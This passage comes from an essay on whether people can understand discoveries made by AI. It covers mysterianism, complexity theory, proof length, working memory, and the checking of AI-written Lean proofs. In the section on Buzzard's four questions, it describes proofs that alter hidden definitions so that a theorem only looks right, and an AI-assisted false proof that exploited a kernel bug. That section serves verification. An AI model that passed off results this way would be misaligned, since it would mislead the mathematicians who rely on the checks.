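- If the second path has an amplitude of −1/2 instead, it is (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0.

So opening a second path can stop particles from arriving at a given place, even though some arrive there when either path is open alone. In general, amplitudes are complex numbers, and the probability is the square of their size. Nothing in everyday life prepares people for this if they think of particles as tiny balls. The physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

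Yet physicists gradually get a feel for quantum mechanics. Boudry and colleagues describe how beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while experts often know roughly what the answer should be before they calculate. Experts develop this intuition partly by comparing the theory with things they already understand. Amplitudes add and cancel much as water waves do, so someone who has watched two sets of ripples meet can begin to see how the contributions from two open paths could cancel out. Physicists can also use another mathematical version of the theory, based on Wigner functions, which look much like ordinary probabilities except that they can be negative. This version makes the same predictions but suggests different comparisons.

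A comparison can build on an earlier one. Ernest Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, which had once been hard to understand too. Newton had explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop so fast that it never lands. Teachers later drop the planetary atom because it is wrong in important ways, but by then it has helped students reach a better theory.

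Quantum mechanics is good evidence that people can understand a theory far outside ordinary experience. It is only one case, though, and people discovered the theory themselves. Boudry and colleagues accept that one day only a few people, and eventually nobody, may be able to understand some theories.

### Do tools only lead back to human concepts?

McGinn had set out the basis of a reply to this argument about tools long before Boudry and colleagues made it. McGinn (1994) says that a mind forms concepts and theories according to principles it starts with, and that people can't get beyond their own "specific kinds of data and modes of inference". A microscope or brain scanner turns something people can't perceive into an image or reading that they can. If the property that explains consciousness isn't the kind of thing the senses can present, better images won't help. McGinn points out that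 the microscopic processes scientists have found in the brain seem to explain consciousness no better than the brain's visible shape does.

A computer's output has the same problem, since someone has to interpret it using concepts that people can form. In a comment below his essay *Limits of Intelligence*, McGinn responds to a reader who thinks faster processing could transform human intelligence. He says that machines keep getting faster, but human reasoning will not improve much without a change in the brain. *Human intelligence* (Boudry, 2019) takes a comic example of output without understanding from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A computer announces that the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything is 42, and nobody knows what this means.

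McGinn is right that such a tool doesn't extend anyone's understanding. But some tools do change which concepts people can form. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians solved certain equations by calculating with the square roots of negative numbers, even though such roots seemed impossible to them. The notation let them work with these numbers before they understood them. Around 1800, mathematicians found a way to represent the numbers as points on a plane, and students now learn about them at school.

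McGinn could answer that the concept must always have been within human range, since people did acquire it. That is true, but it makes his claim very hard to test, because he can say that people might be closed to any idea they haven't yet grasped, and that they never were if they later grasp it.

Boudry and colleagues argue that mysterians, who claim that people will never understand some things, must show that no combination of tools could help, including tools not yet invented. To show this for consciousness, McGinn would need to know a great deal about both consciousness and the human mind, including why the mind can't understand consciousness, but he says that people can't have some of that knowledge.

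Boudry also argues that because nothing can be said about unknown unknowns, it is arrogant to assume that some of them will stay unknown for ever. By the same reasoning, it would be just as arrogant to assume that we will eventually discover all of them.

### Can anyone give an example?

In *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, McGinn (2021) accepts that nobody can give an example of a fact completely inaccessible to people, but he denies that this makes the idea of such a fact incoherent.

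It seems possible to know that something exists without being able to give an example of it. People will only ever think about a finite number of whole numbers individually, so there are whole numbers that nobody will ever think about. Nobody can name one, because naming it would mean thinking about it. We can prove that such numbers exist, but nobody has proved that there are truths people can't conceive.

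McGinn thinks partial examples are possible, because a mind can be in contact with something without having the concepts to describe it. An ape sees the sun every day but has no concept of the centre of the solar system. Similarly, people can refer to a bat's experience of finding its way by echoes, an example the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974, but McGinn thinks they can't know what the experience is like. On this view, they still wouldn't know even if they learned everything about how a bat's brain works.

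What it is like to be a bat is probably the best candidate for a truth that is closed to people, though an imperfect one. Dennett objected that McGinn just assumes we can't conceive of the bat's experience. Some philosophers also think that knowing what an experience is like is an ability, such as being able to imagine or recognise it, rather than knowledge of a further truth. Even if McGinn is right, people lack the experience, not the intelligence. He says that having the experience would let us understand it, but that no amount of clever thinking would. A machine that had never used echoes to find its way might be no better off than we are. The example therefore gives little reason to expect a theory of physics or a mathematical proof that people could never understand.

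The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a way of thinking wholly untranslatable into ours makes no sense. He was arguing against the popular idea that different cultures or languages might have completely different conceptual schemes, or systems of concepts for making sense of the world. Such a scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable, and Davidson replied that we can't understand truth in a language apart from translation. For example, an English speaker can say that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, where "snow is white" translates the German. If no sentence in a supposed language could ever have a translation, we couldn't say what would make any of them true, and we would have no good reason to call it a language.

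This is a serious problem for anyone who imagines aliens or machines whose thinking has nothing in common with ours. It is much less serious for McGinn, who thinks people and a differently built mind could share most of their concepts and differ over a few. Davidson also discussed partial failures of translation. He argued that when we can't make sense of what a speaker says, we often can't tell whether the speaker has different concepts or just different beliefs. That is a reason to be cautious about claiming to have found an alien concept, but it doesn't guarantee that we could grasp every concept we lack.

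Davidson's argument also depends on what we can make sense of, and McGinn objects to drawing conclusions about the world from that, because "the limits of our minds are just not the limits of reality". Nagel illustrated the point in 1986 by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond the level of a nine-year-old's. If one of them argued that there could be no truths beyond their understanding, we would know that the argument was wrong, because we understand some of those truths. We can't rule out that other beings understand truths that are beyond us in the same way. A follower of Davidson could reply that we share a great deal with nine-year-olds, so this isn't a case of wholly untranslatable thought, but some truths could be closed to us without being wholly untranslatable. A single important theory that people couldn't understand, however good the teaching, would be enough to refute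 the central argument.

### What a differently built mind might understand

McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some kinds of mind can solve it and others can't, as humans can do arithmetic and armadillos can't. He calls it absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. He isn't sure which kind of problem consciousness is. If every mind has to build its concepts from perception and introspection, no mind could understand how it depends on its own body. But a mind that formed all its concepts the way people seem to form mathematical ones might find the problem easy.

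Being more intelligent in the ordinary sense would not be enough to understand consciousness. McGinn says that our descendants could have far larger frontal lobes and still fail to understand it, if they formed concepts as we do. The nineteenth-century physicist John Tyndall, whom Murphy counts among the old mysterians, similarly thought the gap between brain and mind would remain even if our minds and senses were greatly expanded. On this view, an AI system that thought like a person but a million times faster would understand consciousness no better than we do, because understanding it would require a different way of thinking.

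A machine could be worse than people at most things and still understand something that people never will, if McGinn is right that something can be simple in itself yet hard for people to understand. Kuhn, in *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn approved in June 2026, describes McGinn's comparison of consciousness with language. Simple forms of consciousness, such as pain, evolved early and are widespread among animals, while language evolved late and needs a more complex brain. McGinn infers that consciousness is objectively the simpler of the two, although people find it much harder to explain.

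McGinn doubts that any mind could be vastly more intelligent than ours overall. In *Limits of Intelligence*, he compares the world to draughts, which nobody can play much better than a good human player because there is only so much to know about it. He guesses that people may already be about nine tenths of the way to the limit. This guess fits badly with his view that some truths are closed to people, because people can't tell how many such truths there are and so can't know what fraction of all truths they have found. Mathematics also shows no sign of running out of theorems.

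Machines might have blind spots too. Fodor thought that any mind, evolved or not, must have a definite structure that makes some thoughts impossible for it. If so, people and machines could each be closed to truths that the other could grasp. Today's language models are trained largely on human writing, so they probably share many of our blind spots. Researchers can partly test whether they do by examining the concepts that AI systems use internally.

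If a machine developed a theory of consciousness that people could not understand, they might still be able to test it. The theory could predict which unresponsive patients were conscious, and doctors could compare the predictions with what patients remembered if they recovered. If the predictions were accurate, people would have good reason to believe the theory and might use it to decide how to treat patients. But if McGinn is right, the machine could never teach people why the theory was true, because they could not form the concepts they needed.

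## When does "in principle" stop helping in practice?

Even if no truth is closed to the human mind, some truths might take people too long to reach. Turing's clerk can work through any program that an AI system runs, but only because "in principle" allows unlimited time. A rough sum shows how much time the clerk might need. Suppose a language model needs a trillion operations, mostly multiplications and additions, to produce one word, and the clerk does one every ten seconds:

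10¹² × 10 seconds = 10¹³ seconds ≈ 317,000 years

One person doing a language model's arithmetic by hand would need about 317,000 years to produce a single word, which is roughly as long as our species has existed. A thousand-word answer would take 317 million years. If eight billion people shared the work perfectly and never slept, they could produce a word every 21 minutes and finish the answer in about two weeks. But a reasoning model may write a million words before it answers, which would take them 40 years. Doing a tiny share of the arithmetic wouldn't help any of them understand the answer better.

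If people could reach a discovery only by retracing a machine's every operation, it would be within reach in principle, but that wouldn't help anyone understand it. People don't usually follow ideas this way, though. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each passed on one signal a second, working through one second of a mathematician's thought by hand, at ten seconds per signal, would take about 32 million years. Nobody has to do this to understand her proof, because she can explain it. Whether people can follow a machine's discovery therefore depends on whether there is a much shorter route to it than the one the machine took.

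### Feasible and infeasible problems

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, and mainly how these grow with the size of the problem, n. Researchers generally call a method feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², and infeasible if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ.

The table compares a person who does one step every ten seconds with a computer that does a billion steps a second. The person's method takes n² steps, while the computer's takes 2ⁿ.

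| Problem size n | Person, n² steps | Computer, 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 minutes | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 2.5 hours | 1 second |
| 50 | 7 hours | 13 days |
| 100 | 28 hours | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster would hardly change this. In the same time, it could solve problems only about ten units larger, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. On large problems, a good method helps far more than a faster computer.

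Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, describe a conference that has room for only 100 of 400 philosophers. The organisers have a list of pairs who don't get along, and want to invite 100 people with no such pair among them. In principle, they could try every possible group. Šekrst and Skansi calculate that this could take a supercomputer more than 30,000 years, but they have miscounted the groups. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ of them, so a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about 7 × 10⁷⁰ years. Checking a finished guest list is much easier, because 100 guests make only 4,950 pairs, which one person could look up in about 14 hours.

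The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that philosophers miss something important when they ask only whether a problem is computable. He says the differences complexity theorists study are usually "so vast that one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well". For example, reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book are both finite tasks, but the second is so much larger that it is a different kind of task.

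One of his examples concerns Turing's result that no set procedure can decide, for every formula, whether it has a proof. A computer can still decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string of that length. If the symbols are 0s and 1s and n is 1,000, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and the stars would burn out long before the search ended. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann that a machine that could do this in about n or n² steps would have enormous consequences, because it could replace mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Whether any feasible method exists is essentially the P versus NP problem, which is still open. In computability theory, Gödel's machine and the exhaustive search both count as solutions, because both always finish.

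Aaronson makes a similar point about knowledge. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Someone might try to beat the record with "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". This describes exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it, yet nobody would say that we know it. Aaronson explains that we have a fast method for writing out the digits of the record prime but not of the next one. He suggests that knowing something often means having a method that gives the right answers in a reasonable time. By this standard, people would not know a discovery that they could reach only through 317 million years of arithmetic, just as they do not know the next prime.

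Defenders of the central argument can reply that they never said anything about reasonable times. Aaronson grants that complexity theory tends not to help when we only want to know whether one fact determines another, however long the chain of reasoning between them. Complexity theory therefore can't refute the claim that every discovery is within reach in principle, but it does show that we can infer very little from that claim about what people will ever understand.

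### Are typical problems as hard as the worst ones?

Complexity theorists often classify a problem by its hardest cases, and a common objection is that the cases people care about may be much easier. Suppose all 400 philosophers on the conference list are either dualists, who think the mind is not physical, or physicalists, who think it is, and every quarrel is between the two camps. The organisers can then invite 100 people from the larger camp and finish in a minute. There are still about 2 × 10⁹⁶ possible groups, but the organisers don't need to search through them once someone thinks of sorting the philosophers into camps.

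The line between feasible and infeasible is also crude. A method that took n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on an input of size n would count as feasible but be useless, and one that took 1.00000001ⁿ steps would count as infeasible but be fast for any input of ordinary size. Aaronson replies that such methods are rare in practice, though he thinks nobody has properly explained why.

He also points out that researchers now study average difficulty as well as the worst case. Modern cryptography depends on problems that seem to be hard in nearly every randomly chosen case, since a code that was safe only in the worst case would be useless. But most of the field's claims about difficulty are unproved and can turn out to be wrong. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof. It is also hard to define a "typical" problem. Mathematicians don't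 choose theorems at random, and Aaronson wonders whether they have made so much progress partly because they favour problems whose special structure makes them easier.

The objection seems right but incomplete. A particular discovery may be within people's reach even if it belongs to a difficult class of problems. But a machine may find a structure that people have overlooked, which would make the problem easy for the machine while it remains hard for everyone else.

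These results are mainly about finding answers, and the central argument also allows people to learn answers from a machine. A guest list that took a supercomputer a century to find would still take 14 hours to check. The time it takes to work through a mathematical proof depends on its length, which depends to a surprising extent on the concepts we use.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In first-order arithmetic, we can make statements about all numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds statements about all sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds statements about all sets of those sets, and so on. Each system can also prove some statements that the previous one can't. In 1936 Gödel noticed that moving up a level can also "shorten, by an extraordinary amount, infinitely many of the proofs already available".

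Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives the exact result. Take any computable function g, however fast it grows. There are infinitely many statements with proofs in both systems for which

k > g(l)

where k is the length of the shortest proof in the weaker system and l is the length of the shortest proof in the stronger one. If g(l) is 2ˡ, for instance, a statement of this kind with a 100-line proof in the stronger system would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ lines, or about 10³⁰, in the weaker one. We could choose a g that grows much faster and there would still be infinitely many such statements.

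A short argument shows that no computable limit on the difference is possible. Take a statement S that the stronger system proves and the weaker one can't. For any other statement T, the stronger system has a quick proof of "S or T", because it follows immediately from S. Suppose there were a computable limit on how much longer the weaker system's shortest proof could be, whenever it has one. A computer could then generate every proof in the weaker system up to that limit. If none proved "S or T", the weaker system would have no proof of it. The computer could therefore decide, for each T, whether T follows from the weaker system plus the assumption that S is false. But no procedure can decide this for a consistent system that contains ordinary arithmetic, so there can't be such a limit.

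### Boolos's curious inference

In a 1987 paper called *A Curious Inference*, the philosopher George Boolos gave an example that anyone can follow. In everyday terms, imagine an endless row of dominoes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first one falls, and every domino that falls knocks over the next. Boolos's conclusion is that domino number f(5, 5) falls, where f follows these rules:

- f(n, 1) = 2
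- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The function soon produces enormous values. f(1, x) is 2x, and f(2, x) is 2 to the power of x. f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s, each one the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) is 65,536. Then f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

The conclusion is obviously true, since all the dominoes fall. But proving it in first-order logic more or less means going along the row: domino 1 falls, so domino 2 falls, so domino 3 falls. Boolos estimated that any such proof would contain at least f(4, 4) symbols. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰, so nobody could write the proof down.

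In second-order logic, the full proof takes less than a page. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, for every number it contains, the next number too. Let N be the collection of everything that belongs to all inductive sets. The main step is to show that if n and x are in N, f(n, x) is in N as well:

1. f(1, x) is in N, because we can get to it from 2 by repeatedly adding 2.
2. Suppose that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. Then the same is true of f(n + 1, x). It starts at 2, and we get each later value by applying f(n, ·) to the value before, which keeps us in N.
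3. So f(n, x) is in N for all n and x in N, including f(5, 5).

The set of dominoes that fall is inductive, so it contains everything in N. Therefore domino f(5, 5) falls, and we can prove this without working out how big f(5, 5) is.

In *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, Ketland (2022) wrote the proof out as fourteen short lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked each one quickly. Automated provers have since found a short proof and the lemmas it needed, but only after people supplied suitable definitions such as "inductive".

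Ketland also gives an example with much smaller numbers. If 100 people live in the 99 houses on a street, at least two of them share a house. People find this obvious because they see that there are more people than houses. Ketland estimates that the shortest first-order proof that doesn't mention numbers or sets would probably have over 100 million symbols. His computer took 21 minutes to prove a version of this principle with the number set to just seven.

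Boolos concluded that standard first-order logic is a poor model of how people recognise that one thing follows from another. His conclusion also undermines the idea that people could understand a discovery by following elementary steps. Someone who started on the 100-kilometre proof would probably give up in the first few metres, and would understand the result less well than a child who had counted the people and the houses.

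However, the same examples partly support the central argument. A proof too long to fit in the universe could be written in a page because people had the concept of a set. If a machine's result looks hopelessly long, there may be a concept that makes it short, and people may be able to learn that concept even if they would never have thought of it.

The speed-up theorem doesn't guarantee that such a concept exists. It applies to infinitely many statements but not all, and every system of this kind has some short theorems whose shortest proofs are extremely long. Shortening a proof in this way may also require new assumptions. Boolos's short proof assumes that certain sets exist, and some philosophers deny that they do. If a machine shortened a proof by adding an unfamiliar axiom, people would have to decide whether to believe the axiom.

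The theorem could even put people at a disadvantage if a machine had a short proof that depended on a concept they couldn't learn. They could ask for a translation into concepts they already had, but the translation might be longer by any computable factor, which would make it as useless to them as Boolos's first-order proof.

### How much can people keep in mind?

Even a short proof may be hard to understand if the reader has to hold many parts of it in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items this way. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) argued that the limit is closer to four.

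An item here can be a group of things that belong together. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four items for someone who recognises each group. The limit also varies with the material. In the studies that paper describes, people could remember about eight digits, six words, or four or five colours, but only one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes, but all of these estimates are small.

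To understand a theory, people usually have to remember its parts and see how they affect each other. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested how many variables people can relate in this way. They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose fertiliser makes watered plants grow an extra 6 cm but dry plants only 2 cm. The 4 cm difference is a two-way interaction between fertiliser and water. If that difference is 4 cm in the sun but 1 cm in the shade, the three-way interaction is 3 cm. A four-way interaction is a difference between two three-way interactions, and so on.

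Halford's team gave 30 academics bar graphs of interactions between two to five made-up variables and asked them to complete sentences to match the graphs. The participants were used to interpreting this kind of data, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005). The researchers chose unfamiliar problems in which all the variables mattered together, to stop people from breaking them into smaller parts. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables people did no better than chance. One participant reported repeatedly losing information.

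The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes Halford's conclusion that if the world had five dimensions, "we would not be able to understand it". This goes much too far, because the experiment had only 30 participants and one kind of task, and mathematicians already use equations to understand tesseracts and shapes with many more dimensions.

Even the five-way interaction is easy to calculate on paper. If each variable has two possible values, there are 32 bars. Subtracting them in pairs leaves 16 differences, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, for a total of 31 subtractions. A person can do all of them correctly and still have no idea what the final number means for the plants.

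### Do grouping and writing remove the limit?

Grouping can greatly increase how much people can handle. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011) point out in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* that groups can contain other groups. Readers combine strokes into letters, letters into words, words into phrases and phrases into paragraphs. The number of basic items covered grows exponentially with the number of levels. If every group had four members, ten levels would cover 4¹⁰ basic items, or more than a million.

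Practice helps too. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, mention someone who, after a year of practice, could repeat back about 80 digits by arranging familiar groups into larger ones. Their own experiments suggest that new groups form much more easily when the material has a clear structure. People tried to remember several sets of items, such as three colours followed by three shapes. When there were pauses between the sets, people who remembered one item fewer from the first set remembered more than one extra item from the others. Without the pauses, they gained only about 0.44 of an item. A machine's proof that comes as a million lines with no breaks may be hard to learn for a similar reason, and dividing it into lemmas could help a great deal.

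But Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan think a group takes up only one place in the mind while someone is storing it, and several when they unpack it to use its contents. Someone might easily remember four large groups and still be unable to compare all their contents at once.

The connections between things also seem harder to hold in mind than the things themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list and very rarely words that weren't on it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged.

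Writing helps with this as well, because a diagram can record connections as easily as a list records items. With enough paper, people can go back to any part of an argument as often as they like. But someone still has to notice which parts affect each other, and this may require keeping them all in mind at once.

A combination lock shows when that would be a serious problem. Suppose a lock has five dials with ten digits each. If each dial clicks at the right digit, we can set them one at a time in at most 50 tries. If nothing clicks until all five digits are right, we may need 100,000. Grouping and notes are very useful for problems like the first lock, where people can recognise a correct partial answer and write it down before going on. They help much less if three of the five pieces of an idea look unrelated until the other two are in place, because nobody has a reason to group those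 three. A mind that could consider all five together might see the connection immediately.

We don't know how many discoveries yield nothing useful until every piece is in place. Much of the history of science seems to consist of discoveries built from partial results that were useful in themselves, but this may be misleading, because people would rarely have found the other kind. Language models may be better placed to find them because they can take in hundreds of thousands of words at a time, although they don't necessarily make good use of all of it.

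People may be able to learn an idea they couldn't find, just as they can open the silent lock in a few seconds once somebody tells them the combination. A machine could tell people which five facts belong together and name the group, so that they could treat it as a single item. They would have to be careful not to lose what mattered when grouping the facts. Halford warned that people with too many variables to consider may fall back on a simpler version of the task and make the wrong decision.

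The hardest case would be an idea that makes sense only to someone who holds, say, twenty connected things in mind at once, and that nobody could divide into smaller parts without losing the point. Unlimited time and paper wouldn't help people understand it, because their working memory would still be too small, and so a difference in amount would have become a difference in kind. We don't know of any idea like this. If one exists, we might expect able people with good teachers to understand each part separately but fail whenever they tried to put the parts together.

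## Is checking a result the same as understanding it?

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with the guest list for the philosophers' conference. Factoring is a simpler case. Suppose we want to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give 1,022,117. The obvious method is to try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and 168 primes fail before 1,009 works. Someone who has the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, can confirm it with a single multiplication.

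Finding a proof may also take decades, but checking it only means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. About a hundred years ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, as "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B" (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Like Turing's clerk, someone could check the whole list without knowing what any of it was about.

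### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that does this checking. The author writes the theorem in a formal language, for example "for every whole number n, there is a prime p that is at least as large as n", and then writes a proof. Authors rarely spell out every elementary step, and instead use tactics, which are small programs that search for the missing steps. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, say that the tactics' output is often unintelligible.

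The tactics don't have to be intelligible, or even reliable, because every proof has to pass through the kernel, a small program that checks each step against fixed rules. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the component that Lean users have to trust. If it works properly, it rejects any invalid step, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it.

If a proof passes Lean's checks, its formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, but *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that the statement may not mean what its author intended. The manual also groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends stricter checks for them.

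### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, a little under half of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, responded with *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. It gives four questions to ask before believing that an AI-written formal proof establishes a theorem:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem? Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. A careless version of the theorem is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles the false statement without complaint, although nobody could prove it.
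2. Does the code compile? Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory. He needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
3. Does the code prove that exact statement? Someone could change a definition deep in the code so that the final theorem only looks like the right one. A tool called comparator guards against this by comparing the theorem with a separate, trusted copy of the statement.
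4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? In July 2026 the kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the false proof also got past a slightly out-of-date version of a second checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving the report.

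Kernel bugs are much less worrying now that a false proof would have to get past several independent programs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the additional checkers, including one with a formal proof that it is consistent if a standard form of set theory is.

Checking that the formal statement matches the theorem is harder to automate, because somebody has to know what the theorem means. DeDeo and Duede mention an early formalisation of a theorem about primes that defined "prime" in a way that made no number prime, so the proof was valid but established nothing about actual primes. Buzzard's more recent example is a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. Its essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.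 For around 38 of the OpenAI papers, the Lean code doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

These tests can be very convincing when people carry them out. Volunteers confirmed that an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four within about a day of its release, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But the tests only address whether a theorem is true, and a proof could pass them all without anyone knowing why the theorem holds.

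### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had faced this situation before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in that map, because any four-colouring of a suitable smaller map would lead to one for the whole map. The smallest map therefore can't exist, so no map needs a fifth colour.

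The published list had 1,834 arrangements, and the computer ran for over a month. Nobody could check its work by hand. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that Appel and Haken later found that 1,482 arrangements were enough, which was still far too many to check by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what counts as mathematical knowledge. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through it and check it. Duede and Davey (2024) explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that, on his view, people who believe the theorem rely on the premise that carefully written programs give true answers. This is a claim about equipment, like the claim that a thermometer is accurate, and pure reasoning can't establish it. Tymoczko concluded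 that people know the theorem empirically, as they know the result of an experiment.

The philosophers Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that mathematics had always been partly empirical, so the computer had changed nothing important. Tyler Burge drew the opposite conclusion in 1998. He pointed out that mathematicians rely on memory all the time. Someone halfway through a proof may use a lemma they remember proving that morning without first testing how reliable their memory is. Their reason for believing the lemma is still the proof they remember. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because they knew exactly what it was doing and it followed the same reasoning they would have used.

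Duede and Davey apply Burge's argument to AI. Nobody can follow how a trained neural network reaches its answers, so they don't think its answers alone are enough for mathematical knowledge, even if it has never been wrong. But if the network writes a formal proof and it passes a checker that people understand, Duede and Davey think people then know the theorem by reason alone, even if the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

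Burge's reply seems right about how people can know such a theorem is true. The kernel carries out steps that a patient person could carry out, and it makes fewer mistakes. People can also depend less on any one program by checking the proof with another. Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics* records that Georges Gonthier formally verified the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq in 2004.

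But more checking would not have satisfied everyone. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) says that mathematicians are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours are enough. They understand why checking the list is sufficient, but they know of no reason why every arrangement on it should pass.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the American mathematician William Thurston said the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He thought it had little to do with whether the theorem was true. He also thought mathematicians make progress by improving how people think about mathematics, and that theorems are only part of this.

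In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem for which the hard part was finding the right definitions. Once he had them, the proof took only a few pages. He later used one of the definitions to solve a classical problem, and they became part of a 700-page book on the subject. If a machine had only certified his theorem, mathematicians would have known it was true without gaining the ideas that proved useful elsewhere.

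Thurston's view also carries a risk, because people can feel they understand an argument that is incomplete or wrong. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that one of Thurston's great insights had come with proofs so incomplete that they held up other mathematicians' work. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they added that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful not to assume that others could manage with as little rigour as he could.

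### Must people be able to understand a proof?

In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) say that a genuine proof must satisfy demands for both rigour and understanding. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a valid formal derivation satisfies, from an intelligible one, which requires ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use. Until AI systems began writing proofs, a proof seldom satisfied one notion without the other.

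De Toffoli and Duede were responding to OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They accept that the Lean code makes the result certain, but they call it an answer and not yet a solution. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they give another reason for requiring proofs to be intelligible: in principle, a proof lets a mathematician check the result without taking anyone's word for it.

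On the opposing view, a correct formal derivation is a proof no matter who can read it. This follows from Hilbert's definition, which doesn't mention readers. Nesterov compares proofs with computer programs. Nobody can explain how a neural network chooses its chess moves, yet everyone agrees that it is a program that plays chess.

If a derivation counted as a proof only after someone had understood it, a file could become a proof without any symbol in it changing. De Toffoli and Duede could avoid this by requiring only that people be *able* to understand it. But then they couldn't yet say that an opaque derivation isn't a proof, because nobody knows whether people will come to understand it. If the central argument is right, every derivation would count as a proof.

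Hilbert's definition has a weakness too, because it fits badly with what mathematicians do. Nesterov knows of nobody who has submitted a paper written strictly in Hilbert's system. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. This is a good reason not to judge proofs by correctness alone, but not a reason to deny that a valid derivation proves its theorem.

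It seems clearer to say that a machine has proved a theorem when its derivation is valid, and to say separately whether anyone understands it. De Toffoli and Duede are right that an opaque proof lacks something mathematicians want, but we can say so without redefining "proof". This also fits Duede's earlier paper with Davey, since people can know a theorem is true without having the ideas that explain it.

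### When the checked proof is not the one people read

AI companies often release a formal proof together with a written paper. The machine may have checked a different argument from the one in the paper.

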